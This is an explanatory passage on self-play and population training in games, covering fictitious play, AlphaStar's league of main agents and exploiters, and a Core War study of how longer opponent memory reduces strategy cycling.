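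In one of their games, two players each choose a number. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should choose the highest number available. But against an opponent whose stored numbers go no higher than 7, the best response is never higher than 8, so the store's maximum rises by at most one per round. With 20-bit numbers, the players have about a million choices, and the algorithm needs at least 350,000 rounds on average from a random start. The delay comes from this slow climb, because best responses never go back to an old number. Remembering every past opponent prevents an endless loop among known strategies, but it does not limit how many strategies the players must go through first.

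### The AlphaStar league

In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, using a large population of players that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call a league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses. All of them regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

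The simplest way to use such a store is fictitious self-play, which is based on George Brown's fictitious play of 1951. It computes a best response to an equal mixture of all past strategies, and in two-player zero-sum games this leads to an equilibrium mixture. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the agent wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time, and that it can ignore a strong counter-strategy that makes up only a small part of the mixture.

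In the table with d4, old attacks can crowd out a new one in this way. Suppose the defender has stored six versions of a1 and six of a2 when a3 first appears. Against an equal mixture of all thirteen, d3 concedes 34.6 per cent on average, slightly less than d4, so the defender keeps d3 even though a3 beats it 90 per cent of the time.

AlphaStar's main agents instead met difficult opponents more often. An agent's chance of facing a stored player depended on how often that player beat it, and a player that never won got no games. Half of a main agent's games used this rule with all past players. Another 35 per cent were against current main agents, and the remaining 15 per cent were against past exploiters and against old main players that the agent used to beat but no longer could. This last group directly guards against cycles, because the agent immediately plays more games against an old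 strategy that starts to work again.

In our example, weighting the attacks by their success against d3 raises the share of a3 from 8 to 20 per cent. This gives the defender reason to switch from d3 to d1, the best response to the new weights, but a1 beats d1 90 per cent of the time. Prioritising hard opponents keeps a rare attack from being lost in the average, but the weights and the defence can still cycle if the defender makes a full best response each time.

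The exploiters looked for weaknesses that no stored player had found. Three main exploiters trained against the main agents. Each joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or after a time limit, and then started again from a network that imitated human players. Six league exploiters searched for strategies to beat the entire league. An exploiter only had to beat its targets, so it could specialise in a way that a main agent could not.

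To look for cycles, Vinyals and colleagues played all the league's players against each other and computed the equilibrium mixture at each stage of training. Most of the weight went to recent players. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. In a closed cycle, old players would have kept or regained weight. Smaller experiments compared training methods and measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against its past versions. Agents that played only against current opponents had high ratings but forgot more.

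AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that their anonymous online matches did not measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play. The main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon counter-strategies, even though the league had almost 900 stored players and agents dedicated to finding weaknesses.

### Memory length in Core War

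AlphaStar's league combined several measures, so it is hard to say how much its memory of past opponents contributed. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) varied only the length of this memory in their own method. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory and can overwrite each other's instructions. The goal of each warrior is to make its opponents crash while it keeps running.

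A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and altered existing ones, and an evolutionary search kept the most successful in each category of behaviour. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Training against a single opponent produced narrow specialists. The average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the programs, although 96.3 per cent of the programs lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior.

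In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior to defeat the winners of the previous K rounds, which stayed fixed. With K = 1, the new warrior faced only the latest winner. Kumar and colleagues did 96 runs for each setting, each starting from a different human-written program, and counted the cycles of three among the winners. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduced the total number of cycles by 77 per cent.

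This is good evidence that a longer memory reduces cycling in this game, although almost a quarter of the cycles remained. Some of those may be due to chance, since each result averaged 20 battles with random starting positions and any lead counted as a win. Evenly matched warriors could easily appear to form a cycle under that rule, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how many cycles chance would produce. Each warrior also attacks and defends at once, so the cycles counted are among players that combine both roles.

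More surprisingly, warriors improved against unfamiliar human-written programs at every memory length, including K = 1. A series of winners can therefore contain many cycles and still improve against outsiders, possibly because every search, at any K, started with the code of all previous winners. Even when a warrior faced only the latest opponent, the search could reuse the parts of older programs that had worked.

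With a full history, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues point out that some slowing is expected even without convergence to an equilibrium. Each new winner is a smaller part of a growing set of opponents, so the objective changes less. After 100 rounds, an important new attack would count for only about a hundredth of the objective unless the trainer gave it extra weight.

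### When no stored attack helps

Training against a population tests a defence only against known attacks. In Go, new adversaries beat defences that had stopped the old ones. If a new attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against d4, no amount of practice against a1, a2 and a3 would reveal it.

Even a complete memory of past attacks cannot give the defender a universal defence if none exists. Without d4, the defender has no reason to prefer any single defence against an equal mix of the three stored attacks. The most it can learn from these attacks is to mix the three defences equally.

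Guarding ten sites with nine guards presents the same difficulty. A defender who remembers attacks on nine sites will guard those nine and lose the tenth. Once the defender also remembers an attack on the tenth, every arrangement looks equally good. A developer who trains against all ten attacks and then releases one fixed arrangement still leaves one site unguarded, and a persistent attacker can find it.
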